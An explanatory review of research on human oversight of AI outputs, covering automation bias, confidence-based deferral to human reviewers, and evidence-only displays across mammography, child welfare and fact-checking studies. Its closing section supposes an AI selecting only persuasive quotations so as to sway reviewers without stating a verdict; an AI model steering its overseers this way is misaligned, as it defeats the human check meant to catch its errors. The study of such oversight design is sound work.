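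The radiologists' overall accuracy nevertheless rose from 74% to 80%. In signal detection terms, their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue (d′) improved from 1.33 to 1.75, while their bias (c) went from −0.22, a lean towards recalling women, to 0.20, a lean against. The software gave them useful information but also made them less willing to recall women. A lower threshold might have caught more of the cancers.

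That shift could matter less in routine screening. The radiologists who first read these mammograms, years earlier in the screening programme, had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suspect that the readers in their study gradually noticed how many of the women had cancer and became more willing to recall women. Readers in routine screening are already strict, so they would have fewer doubtful findings to drop.

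The randomised MASAI trial took place in a normal screening population, with few cancers and few AI errors. According to Sánchez, sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% with standard double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Readers may still have missed some cancers because they saw no mark, but if so, the software helped them find more cancers than they missed for this reason.

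### Child-welfare screeners who overrode wrong scores

Workers on a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better at resisting wrong scores. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to send for investigation. Since August 2016, software has used county records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the screen also shows a "mandatory" label, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report.

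For a time, a technical fault fed wrong inputs into the software. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. An error here means a difference from the score the software should have given, which is itself only an estimate of the risk to the child.

The workers did use the software. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for its mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But when the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose score was too low and only about 30% of the others. Reports that should have carried the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

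The investigation results suggest that the workers had noticed real problems. Within the same 11 to 15 range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high, and their corrections were clear only at the top of the scale. They investigated 57% of the reports that received the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports with the label. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from closing these reports, but most errors in the scores were small, so many of the families were probably at fairly high risk anyway.

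The workers' access to other information probably made the largest difference. They had heard the call and could look up the correct data in the county records, whereas the readers in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had no earlier images or medical histories, and those in the study by Bernstein and colleagues had a single frontal X-ray. The fault also came from database queries that returned zeros for things like past contact with the authorities, so it was unrelated to how hard a case was. A cancer that software misses, however, is often hard for people to see as well.

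The county also expected the workers to weigh the score against the call and did not require them to follow it. They had learned to make these decisions before the software existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later would do as well. Feedback from past investigations may have helped, but the study did not test its effect. Because the study analyses past records, it cannot separate these explanations from one another.

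Mammography provides some similar evidence. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who read after a human with those who read after an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised too many false alarms at its chosen threshold.

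### Showing the score, the category or a recommendation

Showing the number behind a category may not prevent automation bias. Dratsch, quoted by the Radiological Society of North America, suggested displaying the probability of each output as a safeguard. But the readers in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues could see the software's scores as well as its marks, and they still dismissed cancers they had previously found. The early-stage residents saw a percentage beside its interpretation and often followed both on the error trials, although the researchers had deliberately made the percentage wrong on those trials too.

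None of these experiments compares readers who saw only the score with readers who saw only the category. The closest comparison is in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), which tested six ways of showing how likely each part of an AI-written answer was to be accurate. Some coloured all the text by its score, while others highlighted only the parts beyond a threshold. Participants trusted the model more with all six displays than with plain text. They reported their trust and how easy they found it to check the answer, so the experiment does not establish whether either kind of display helped them catch mistakes.

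The wording of a flag may matter more than its precision. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls about men in a mental-health crisis and asked them to choose between sending medical help and sending the police. The researchers had trained one AI to suggest the police more often if the man was African-American or Muslim. They presented its output to some participants as a recommendation to call the police, and to others only as a flag for a risk of violence.

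Without AI, participants showed no detectable bias. With the biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and other participants' odds were 1.55 times as high. With the flags, neither group's odds differed significantly by race. The uncertainty ranges for the two displays overlap, so these figures alone do not prove that the flags reduced the bias. There is clearer evidence that clinicians followed the flags less than the recommendations. A recommendation from the biased AI multiplied their odds of calling the police by 2.82, while the equivalent flag had no detectable effect (odds ratio 0.87).

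The flag left participants free to judge what the risk required, but it may also have been easy to ignore. The unbiased AI's flags still influenced clinicians, multiplying their odds of calling the police by 1.57. Among the other participants, those flags multiplied the odds by only 1.18, which could be chance, while the unbiased AI's recommendations multiplied them by 2.87.

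## Dividing cases between AI and human by a confidence threshold

Deferral splits cases between the AI and human reviewers. The AI rates every case and calculates its confidence in each rating. If the confidence is above a threshold, the AI's rating is final and no one reviews it. Otherwise, the case goes to a human reviewer, who may never see the AI's rating. Machine-learning researchers call this selective prediction or learning to defer.

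Dividing cases by a confidence threshold protects a reviewer's independence better than any warning label, because she never sees the AI's verdict and so cannot copy it. But it protects her judgment only on the cases she receives. If the AI is wrong and its confidence is above the threshold, no human judges the case.

Let q be the share of cases that the AI keeps, A its accuracy on them, and H the reviewers' accuracy on the rest. The accuracy of the whole system is

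qA + (1 − q)H

The improvement over using the AI alone depends only on the deferred cases. If the AI would have scored D on those, the improvement is

(1 − q)(H − D)

Deferral therefore helps only if people do better than the AI on the cases where it is unsure. They don't need to be better overall.

### DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues tested deferral on their 1,918 chatbot sentences by running the AI fact-checker 50 times on each. On average, about 33 of the 50 outputs passed an automatic format check. They used the most common verdict among these valid outputs as the AI's rating and the share that agreed with it as the confidence. With 33 valid outputs and a threshold of 0.62, the AI's rating is used if 21 outputs agree (0.64), and the sentence goes to a human if only 20 do (0.61).

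The human ratings came from 475 online workers without AI assistance, who gave each sentence 5.5 ratings on average. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the workers' majority vote on 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for this vote, which is still below the AI's score.) On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Those sentences are 14.6% of the total, so deferring them adds

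0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

and raises accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the 89.3% is probably a little optimistic. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the improvement did not depend much on the exact choice. When more practised raters later judged the same sentences, the threshold of 0.62 gave 90.3%, but this does not show how well it would work on new sentences.

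The researchers also combined the ratings afterwards. The workers had rated all 1,918 sentences, easy and hard, without being told that an AI had low confidence on some of them. In a working system, reviewers would receive only the low-confidence sentences and would probably know why.

### Errors above the threshold

This table gives an estimate of how many of the AI's errors a person would see. The error counts are calculated from the AI's published accuracy on the full set and on the deferred sentences.

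| Confidence | Sentences | AI accuracy | AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 (AI decides) | 1,638 | 92.4% | about 125 |
| 0.62 or below (people decide) | 280 | 60.5% | about 111 |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | about 236 |

More than half of the AI's errors are above the threshold, where no human reviews them, so the system's accuracy could not exceed 93.5% even if reviewers got every deferred sentence right. In a later round, single unaided raters were right on only 61.5% of the deferred sentences that the AI got wrong. Assigning one such rater to each deferred sentence would therefore correct about 68 of the AI's 236 errors, or 29%.

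The share of the AI's errors that reach a person can be much smaller when the AI defers fewer cases. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a system to sort photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti into those with and without an animal. It deferred only about 1% of them, which would have cut the human work on a typical month's images from 302 hours to about three. The AI was right on 57.7% of the 1,297 deferred test images and 97.8% of the roughly 149,000 others. It therefore made about 550 errors on the deferred images and 3,300 on the rest, so about six in seven of its errors never reached a person. That proportion may be acceptable for a conservation project but would be alarming in a safety test.

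Confidence based on repeated samples measures how consistently the AI gives the same answer. If the AI finds and relies on the same misleading web page in every sample, its confidence will be high even though its answer is wrong.

Raising the threshold would send people more of the AI's errors, but also many of its correct verdicts. In DeepMind's study, 611 sentences had a confidence of 0.75 or less, more than twice as many as at 0.62. At 0.75, the benefit to average accuracy had disappeared, because the workers were wrong more often than the AI on the added sentences. A developer who sets the threshold to maximise average accuracy will stop well before people see most of the AI's errors.

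### What to tell the reviewer

A reviewer can be told that the AI deferred the case, what its verdict was, both, or neither. Bondi and colleagues tested all four options on 198 online participants. Each participant judged 80 deferred wildlife images, 20 under each option. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on exactly half.

Participants were most accurate when they knew only that the AI had deferred (61.9%, compared with 58.4% with no message). Averaged over the conditions, knowing about the deferral raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, and seeing the AI's verdict lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8%. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people who saw the word "deferred" expected a hard image and looked more carefully, but the study did not measure how long they looked.

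The verdict did more harm than good because of the images it got wrong. Compared with no message, the verdict alone raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. The AI would have to be right on 63% of deferred images (8.7/13.8) for the gains to offset the losses, but it was right on only 57.7% of the full set of deferred test images. A deferral system doesn't send people the cases where the AI is confident enough to reach that level of accuracy.

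The AI's verdict could also mislead participants more than it could help them. Those who had not seen it were already right on 66.3% of the images that the AI got right, but they were close to guessing on the images it got wrong, with 50.5% correct. The verdict also influenced people more when they were less sure of their own answer.

Every participant saw all four messages, and the researchers did not tell them that the AI had deferred every image. Participants may therefore have thought that images without the word "deferred" were easy for the AI, which could have made them less careful in the comparison conditions. The advantage of announcing a deferral might be smaller if every case in a reviewer's queue carried the same message.

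Telling people that an AI has deferred to them can also distort their judgment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them, and each disease had its own treatment. The clinicians first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw the AI's score for every disease, while the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead. The second group had to acknowledge that a deferral did not mean the disease was absent.

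The table shows their decisions on the diseases for which the AI's score was wrong or the system withheld it.

| | Right decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI's score shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Deferral prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the missed treatments. Greater reluctance to treat does not fully explain this, because reluctant clinicians should also have given fewer unneeded treatments than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians read a deferral as a sign that the disease was absent, despite the confirmation. Alternatively, the scores still on the screen may have drawn attention to the other diseases. In the wildlife study, each image had only one question, so hiding the verdict left no other AI output to consider.

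Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work and 2 points among those who had. Experience may help, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and older people, and the study was too small to test the difference.

The deferral system in this study was unusually good because the researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong score, along with a few right ones. A real system doesn't have the true diagnoses, so it would have shown clinicians the wrong scores it was confident in.

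Both experiments undermine an assumption developers often make when predicting how well deferral will work, which is that people would judge deferred cases the same way they judged them without AI. The 89.3% in DeepMind's study rests on this assumption. A change in the mix of cases could also affect people's judgments. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues warn that radiologists are likely to recall a larger share of healthy women when software sends them mainly high-risk mammograms, as readers of the cancer-rich list in their study did.

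### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

Breast screening provides much larger tests, although neither of the two main systems leaves a scan entirely to the AI. In Sweden's MASAI trial, one radiologist instead of the usual two read scans with a risk score below 10, whereas pure deferral would have left those scans to the AI alone.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results for almost 106,000 randomly assigned women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due. This rate reflects what screening missed, including cancers that both the software and the radiologist overlooked. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 with standard reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore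 ruled out an increase of more than 20%, the limit set in advance, but did not establish a reduction.

The software's higher detection rate did not come with more false alarms. Sánchez describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of women with the software and 2.0% without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

These results are good for patients but provide little evidence about reviewer independence. The trial changed the number of readers and also showed them the AI's scores and marks, so it can't separate the effects of these two changes.

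Many of the cancers that screening misses receive low scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study of the same software, found that only about 45% of interval cancers had received a score of 10. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% or so would have gone to one radiologist instead of two.

Germany's PRAIM study used two thresholds. The study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where two radiologists read every scan. Software from the company Vara, whose staff were among the researchers, tagged the scans it rated least suspicious as "normal". For the scans it rated most suspicious, it showed nothing unless a radiologist judged the scan normal. An alert then appeared, marking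 the suspicious region, and the radiologist could change the judgment or reject the alert. The remaining scans got no tag or alert, although a radiologist who knew the system could infer from a missing tag that the scan was not among the least suspicious.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of them used the software to read the scans, compared with 5.7 when none did. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

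The alert appeared on 2,233 scans. Radiologists changed their judgment on 1,077 of them, and 204 of these women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the second radiologist might have caught some. The alert cannot influence a radiologist's first judgment, because it appears only afterward. Radiologists also rejected about half of the alerts, so they were not simply obeying the software. Nobody yet knows how many of those rejections were right, because the women need two to three years of follow-up.

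An alert of this kind catches only the radiologist's mistakes. If the software classifies a cancer as normal with high confidence, the radiologist sees a "normal" tag before looking at the scan. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with the tag and 30 seconds on scans with neither tag nor alert. Normal scans should take less time to read, but trusting the tag would also make radiologists faster.

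The published counts allow a rough check for over-reliance on the tag, because the software also rated the scans in the group without AI.

| Scans that the software rated normal | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a conference of radiologists | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 scans | 1.3 | 2.3 |

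Radiologists found cancer in these scans only about half as often when they used the software. Over-reliance on the tag could explain this, but they sent just as many of the scans for further discussion, which suggests they were still willing to disagree with it. The cancer counts were also small, and the groups were not comparable. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some read the "normal" scans with it and then switched to another program for the rest. They could see the tags in their worklist before choosing, so some who read without the AI may have seen them too. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis because of this selection, and their adjustment may not have removed all of its effects.

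They also calculated the effect of full deferral, in which nobody would have read the scans tagged normal. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, because the alerts found far more cancers than the 20 that would have been lost. Those 20 include only the confident errors that a radiologist noticed. Cancers that the software and both radiologists missed can appear only later, as interval cancers or at the next screening.

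*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score could send the scan to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything. This design preserves the radiologists' independence and a human check on every scan. However, it doesn't reduce the number of initial readings radiologists have to do, which is usually the reason for using a threshold.

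### Catching confident errors

A simple way to address errors above the threshold is to have people check a random sample of the cases that the AI keeps. In DeepMind's study, the AI was wrong on about 7.6% of these cases. A sample of 400 would contain about 31 errors on average and would let the developer estimate the error rate to within roughly 2.6 percentage points, but checking it would correct only the errors in the sample.

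The auditors need to be more accurate than ordinary reviewers, like the trained raters who supplied the study's reference answers. Above the threshold, the workers' majority vote was right on about 82% of sentences and the AI on about 92%. If their errors were unrelated, the AI would be wrong in only about 28% of their disagreements, and overlapping errors would lower this share. An audit by the same workers would therefore mostly turn up the workers' own mistakes. Mixing the audited cases, unmarked, into the ordinary queue would stop reviewers from assuming that the AI is probably right and give them a more normal mix of easy and hard cases.

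Random audits are much less useful when errors are very rare. Radiologists in PRAIM's AI group found about 1.3 cancers per 10,000 scans tagged normal. At that rate, an audit would need about 23,000 scans for a 95% chance of including even one such cancer. Screening programmes can instead count interval cancers, as MASAI did, but that takes years. Developers who test AI outputs seldom have an equivalent measure, because many false sentences never cause visible harm.

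A second AI model can check every case left to the first, and people can review the cases where the two disagree. Suppose the second model is also wrong on 125 of the 1,638 sentences above DeepMind's threshold. If its errors were unrelated to the first model's, the two would disagree on about 231 sentences, including about 116 of the first model's 125 errors. If it repeated half of the first model's errors, only about 62 would be caught. Since capable models increasingly make the same mistakes, a developer using another leading model may catch closer to 62 errors than 116. A weaker model that uses different sources could be a better check, as long as it does not send reviewers too many false alarms.

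The developer must also recheck the threshold as the software, the reviewers and the cases change. The newer version of MASAI's software gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in the trial, so the same rule would now send different women to two readers. In DeepMind's study, unaided raters improved from 67.3% to 74.1% on the deferred sentences between two rounds, and the best threshold for their majority vote was then about 0.70. Raising the threshold from 0.62 to that level would have gained only 0.1 points, so a small error in the threshold did little harm there. An outdated threshold could do much more harm after a larger change, such as a new chatbot that makes different kinds of errors.

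In PRAIM, Vara set its thresholds on separate, older data so that about 60% of scans would get the "normal" tag and 1.5% would be suspicious enough for an alert. The actual shares were 56.7% and 1.5%. A developer can monitor these shares every day as an early warning, without knowing any of the right answers. A sudden shift suggests that the cases or the software have changed, but a steady share is little evidence that the AI is still accurate, because its accuracy can fall while the shares stay the same.

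## Evidence without a verdict

The AI in a deferral system has usually searched for evidence on a case before the system passes it to a person. An evidence-only display shows the reviewer the sources and quotations the AI selected, but hides the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence.

In DeepMind's sample check of a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C, the AI selected three quotations. One gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg, one gives the vitamin C in 100 g of raw strawberries as 58.8 mg, and one gives the amount generally found in fresh strawberries as 5 to 50 mg per 100 g. The AI's written summary uses the 58.8 mg figure and doesn't mention the lower range from the other source. A rater who reads only the quotations has to compare the figures herself and is more likely to notice the conflict.

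### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer an account of why this might work. They argue that people accept wrong answers as a result of a choice about effort, and that they check an AI when checking is cheap compared with what they could gain. They put this in words, but a rough formula would be that people check when

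chance the AI is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × value of a right answer > effort of checking

If an AI is wrong 20% of the time and a check always reveals the error, checking is worth 10 cents when a right answer pays 50 cents, and 0.2 cents when it pays one cent.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy. In some conditions it also highlighted its path, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The highlighted path made no detectable difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes, where following a line takes much less effort than solving the maze, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the path was highlighted. Written directions ("left, up, right") for the same path were no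 better than giving no explanation, probably because they took so much work to follow.

People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer paid 50 cents instead of one cent. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. In the last experiment, participants gave up more pay for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on small ones, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

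These experiments made errors unusually easy to recognise. Anyone can see that a line through a wall is wrong, but the errors in a flawed fact-check are less obvious. The experiments also used the looser definition of over-reliance, which counts every accepted error.

The account still explains why hiding the verdict could help. With a single-recommendation display, the reviewer can accept the verdict without effort. An evidence-only display gives her no verdict to accept, and the selected quotations make it easier to judge the case herself. This display should therefore help least when she could easily have found the same evidence alone.

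Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, found signs that people think harder when they have to draw the conclusion themselves. Participants chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat. In one experiment, some saw a recommendation with an explanation, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat". In another, some saw only the explanation. Both displays improved the immediate choice, but only the explanation alone also improved answers to later questions about the same foods. On those questions, participants gained 34% of the possible improvement, compared with 14% with no explanation, and a replication gave similar results. The AI was always right, so the experiments don't show whether people would have caught an error in an explanation.

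### Ten conditions in DeepMind's study

Jain and colleagues compared displays directly in the second wave of their study. They divided a pool of online raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine each saw a different part of the AI fact-checker's output. The raters judged the 611 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.75 or less, and the main analysis covers the 280 at or below the deferral threshold of 0.62.

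The table shows individual raters' average accuracy on those 280 sentences. Where the paper gives no percentage, "higher" and "lower" mark statistically significant differences from the unaided group.

| Display | All sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
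| Verdict | no clear change | higher | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | no clear change | higher | lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | no clear change | 84% | lower |
| Reasoning or confidence without a verdict (two displays) | no clear change | higher | no clear change |
| Two AI outputs for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

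The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. The unaided figure in the first row also needs an explanation, because the paper gives two. A figure caption puts it at 69.3%, while the appendix repeatedly gives 67.3%. The AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences, so the unaided raters' two separate scores imply an average of

0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5 = 67.4%

The caption is therefore probably wrong, and selected evidence raised accuracy by about six points, not four.

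Evidence alone was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better still when the AI was right, but their accuracy fell by about 16 points when it was wrong. Their ability to tell the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones (d′ in signal detection theory) was about 0.95, little better than the unaided raters' 0.85, and their bias towards the AI's answer (c) rose from 0.14 to 0.60. With evidence alone, d′ was 1.18 and c was 0.23, so most of the accuracy gain from evidence alone came from better judgment.

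Selecting the quotations appears to have mattered as much as hiding the verdict. Raters who saw only the raw search results took longer than any other group and were no more accurate than unaided raters. Like the written directions in the maze experiments, the raw results contained useful information that took too much effort to extract. Raters who saw selected quotations also took longer than unaided raters. The quotations seem to have made their research more productive, but developers who adopt this design are unlikely to save time.

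The result is less certain than the table suggests. The overall gain has a p-value of 0.023, but the study compared nine displays against one baseline, and the strictest correction for that many comparisons would require a value below 0.006. The claim that evidence did no harm when the AI was wrong rests on only about 111 sentences. Judging by the uncertainty in the other comparisons, a true loss of five points could have gone undetected.

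The chance to earn a bonus for accuracy helped unaided raters on the sentences that the AI got wrong, where evidence had made no significant difference. They were right on 67.1% of these sentences with the bonus and 61.4% without it (p = 0.049). When raters with and without evidence could all earn the bonus, evidence no longer produced a significant gain overall (72.4% against 68.9%). This fits the cost-benefit account, because motivated raters may do more of the research themselves.

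*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports an earlier experiment that found the same weakness in written conclusions. In it, 80 crowd workers checked claims with either a search engine or a language model's explanations. Those who read explanations worked faster than those who searched and were about as accurate on average, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong.

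### Practised raters

Jain and colleagues then ran a follow-up to collect enough ratings per sentence for a majority vote. They tested only the evidence display and let anyone from the earlier rounds take part. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and their majority vote was right on 84.5%. When the AI decided the other sentences, combined accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the AI combined with unaided raters.

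The 89.3% came from the first round, when the raters were new to the task. Raters in the follow-up had evidence, and many had experience too. A third wave, also open to earlier participants, provides a better comparison because it included a new unaided group. The table shows how individual accuracy on the 280 sentences changed.

| Round | Unaided | With selected evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Second wave | 67.3% | 73.3% |
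| Follow-up | not tested | 75.1% |
| Third wave | 74.1% | no significant difference from unaided |

Unaided raters in the third wave did almost as well as the evidence-assisted raters in the follow-up. Their majority vote, combined with the AI, reached 90.3%, so practice alone could account for about half of the two-point rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The exact share is unclear because third-wave raters had had more time to practise than those in the follow-up, but the third wave pooled fewer ratings per sentence, which usually makes a majority vote less accurate. With evidence, the third wave's combined accuracy was 90.5%, only 0.2 points higher.

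Practice cannot explain the six-point gain in the second wave, because all ten groups came from the same pool and worked at the same time. Most likely, evidence helped inexperienced raters and the benefit faded as they learned to find good sources themselves. Some of the apparent learning may also be selection, if weaker raters were less likely to return.

The full display, by contrast, became harmful in the third wave. Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence were right on 70.0% of the 280 sentences, four percentage points below the unaided group (p = 0.004). Better raters can lose more accuracy by following an AI that is so often wrong. The same display without the confidence figure made no significant difference.

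The full display may also reduce the benefit of combining raters' judgments, which individual accuracy doesn't measure. In the third wave, majority voting raised accuracy by 0.6 points when raters worked unaided or with evidence alone, but by only 0.2 points when they had the full display at its best threshold. Voting corrects mistakes that raters make separately, and seeing the same verdict may lead them to make the same mistakes. The differences are small, and Jain and colleagues did not test them.

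Developers who use an evidence display should keep testing an unaided group alongside it, because the display may be worth the extra time for new reviewers but not for the same people a few months later.

### Court files with highlighted passages

Designers can also make checking easier without hiding the AI's verdict. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, kept the verdict and linked it to passages in the case file. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant has not responded, as happens in most debt-collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. The court's attorneys spend an average of about four minutes on each request. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it and 10% had inconsistencies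 that should have reduced the amount.

Their assistant checks seven legal requirements, such as whether sworn evidence supports the date of the last payment. It works in this order:

1. Software converts the file, about 55 pages on average, to text and retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant to the requirement.
2. A language model extracts the quotations and tables it needs.
3. The software finds each one in the original file, replaces it with an exact copy, and discards any it cannot find.
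4. The model writes a recommendation ("Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied") and an explanation from the passages that remain.

The reviewer can click a citation to see the passage highlighted on the original page. The model finds its quotations before it writes its conclusion, so it has less opportunity to add sources for an answer it has already given.

Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student had 12 cases and up to ten minutes for each. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher with the assistant, a relative improvement of 6.0%, and students spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. The published figures imply that students were right on about 88% of decisions without the assistant and 94% with it, while the assistant alone was right on about 93%.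 The small difference between students with the assistant and the assistant alone was not statistically significant.

The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a fact. Accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on the date of last payment, and from 86% to 95% on the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. The cost-benefit account predicts this, since finding a date in a long file takes much more effort than confirming it in a highlighted sentence.

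Students still over-relied on the assistant somewhat. Worledge and colleagues compared students who saw a wrong recommendation with students who judged the same cases alone. The assisted students corrected most of the assistant's errors, but they tended to get fewer of these cases right than the unaided students. The loss was only a few cases per requirement, much smaller than the gain on cases where the assistant was right. The published accuracy figures imply only about 100 wrong recommendations in roughly 1,400 decisions, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

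Over-reliance seems to have been milder here than with DeepMind's full display, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute this to the quotations. The legal assistant was right far more often, the questions were more factual, and all the evidence was in one file. Worledge and colleagues also did not test the verdict or the quotations alone. For a court with four minutes per case, the time saved is a strong argument for keeping the verdict, but a developer who uses people to find an AI's errors has less reason to accept the loss.

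Quotations are also less useful when the defect is something missing, because no sentence in the file proves that a required document is absent. If the assistant retrieves the wrong pages, it may report a gap that does not exist, and the reviewer can find the mistake only by searching the file herself. The study contains too few defects to measure this. Students found half of the six defects in the debt's chain of ownership both with and without the assistant.

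### Whether people read the evidence

Evidence can protect a reviewer's judgment only if she reads it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), clickable sources increased reliance on a model's right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. But Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report in *Show me the evidence* that those participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. They suggest that the mere presence of credible sources may have produced some of the effect.

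Warren and colleagues put the evidence inside the task instead. They showed 208 crowd workers eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two documents that opened with one click. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. This time, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The wording of the choice and a five-minute limit that discouraged outside research may have contributed, but having the documents on the same page made them much easier to reach.

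Participants read less of the evidence when the AI gave a written explanation. Of those who saw only the verdict and its certainty, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also saw an explanation. Yet the groups accepted the AI's verdicts at similar rates. Overall, participants accepted 73.4% of its right verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones. The experiment had no unaided group, so it couldn't measure whether the AI made anyone worse at spotting false claims. The results do suggest that people can treat an explanation as a substitute for the evidence behind it, which is a reason to leave it out when the reviewer's job is to check the AI.

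### Genuine quotations that mislead

A quotation can match its source word for word and still mislead. The experiment by Warren and colleagues included the claim that a windmill could "spin until it falls apart" without generating as much energy as it took to build. The claim came from a misrepresented quotation, which originally said that a badly placed windmill might never repay that energy but that one on a good site could do so in three years or less. The first half, quoted alone, would pass an automatic check for exact wording like the ones DeepMind and the Stanford team used.

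Choosing only some of the available sources can mislead in the same way. Suppose a reviewer thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false and then reads three quotations that support it. If she considers each twice as likely to turn up when the claim is true, she calculates

1:1 × 2:1 × 2:1 × 2:1 = 8:1

and becomes 89% sure. But if the AI can find three supporting quotations for almost any claim, true or false, and leaves out the rest, they are no evidence at all and she should still be at 50%. She never saw a verdict, yet the AI has moved her as far as a verdict might have.

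DeepMind's display was vulnerable to this. Its model had learned to look for evidence on both sides, but the researchers chose each displayed output from those that agreed with the AI's majority verdict. An automatic check also required the hidden reasoning to cite every selected quotation. Raters in the evidence-only group therefore saw the sources behind a conclusion they were not shown. Their accuracy did not fall when the AI was wrong, so the selection probably did little damage on average. However, the AI's mistakes were ordinary ones, and the result may not hold for an AI that has learned which quotations persuade raters.

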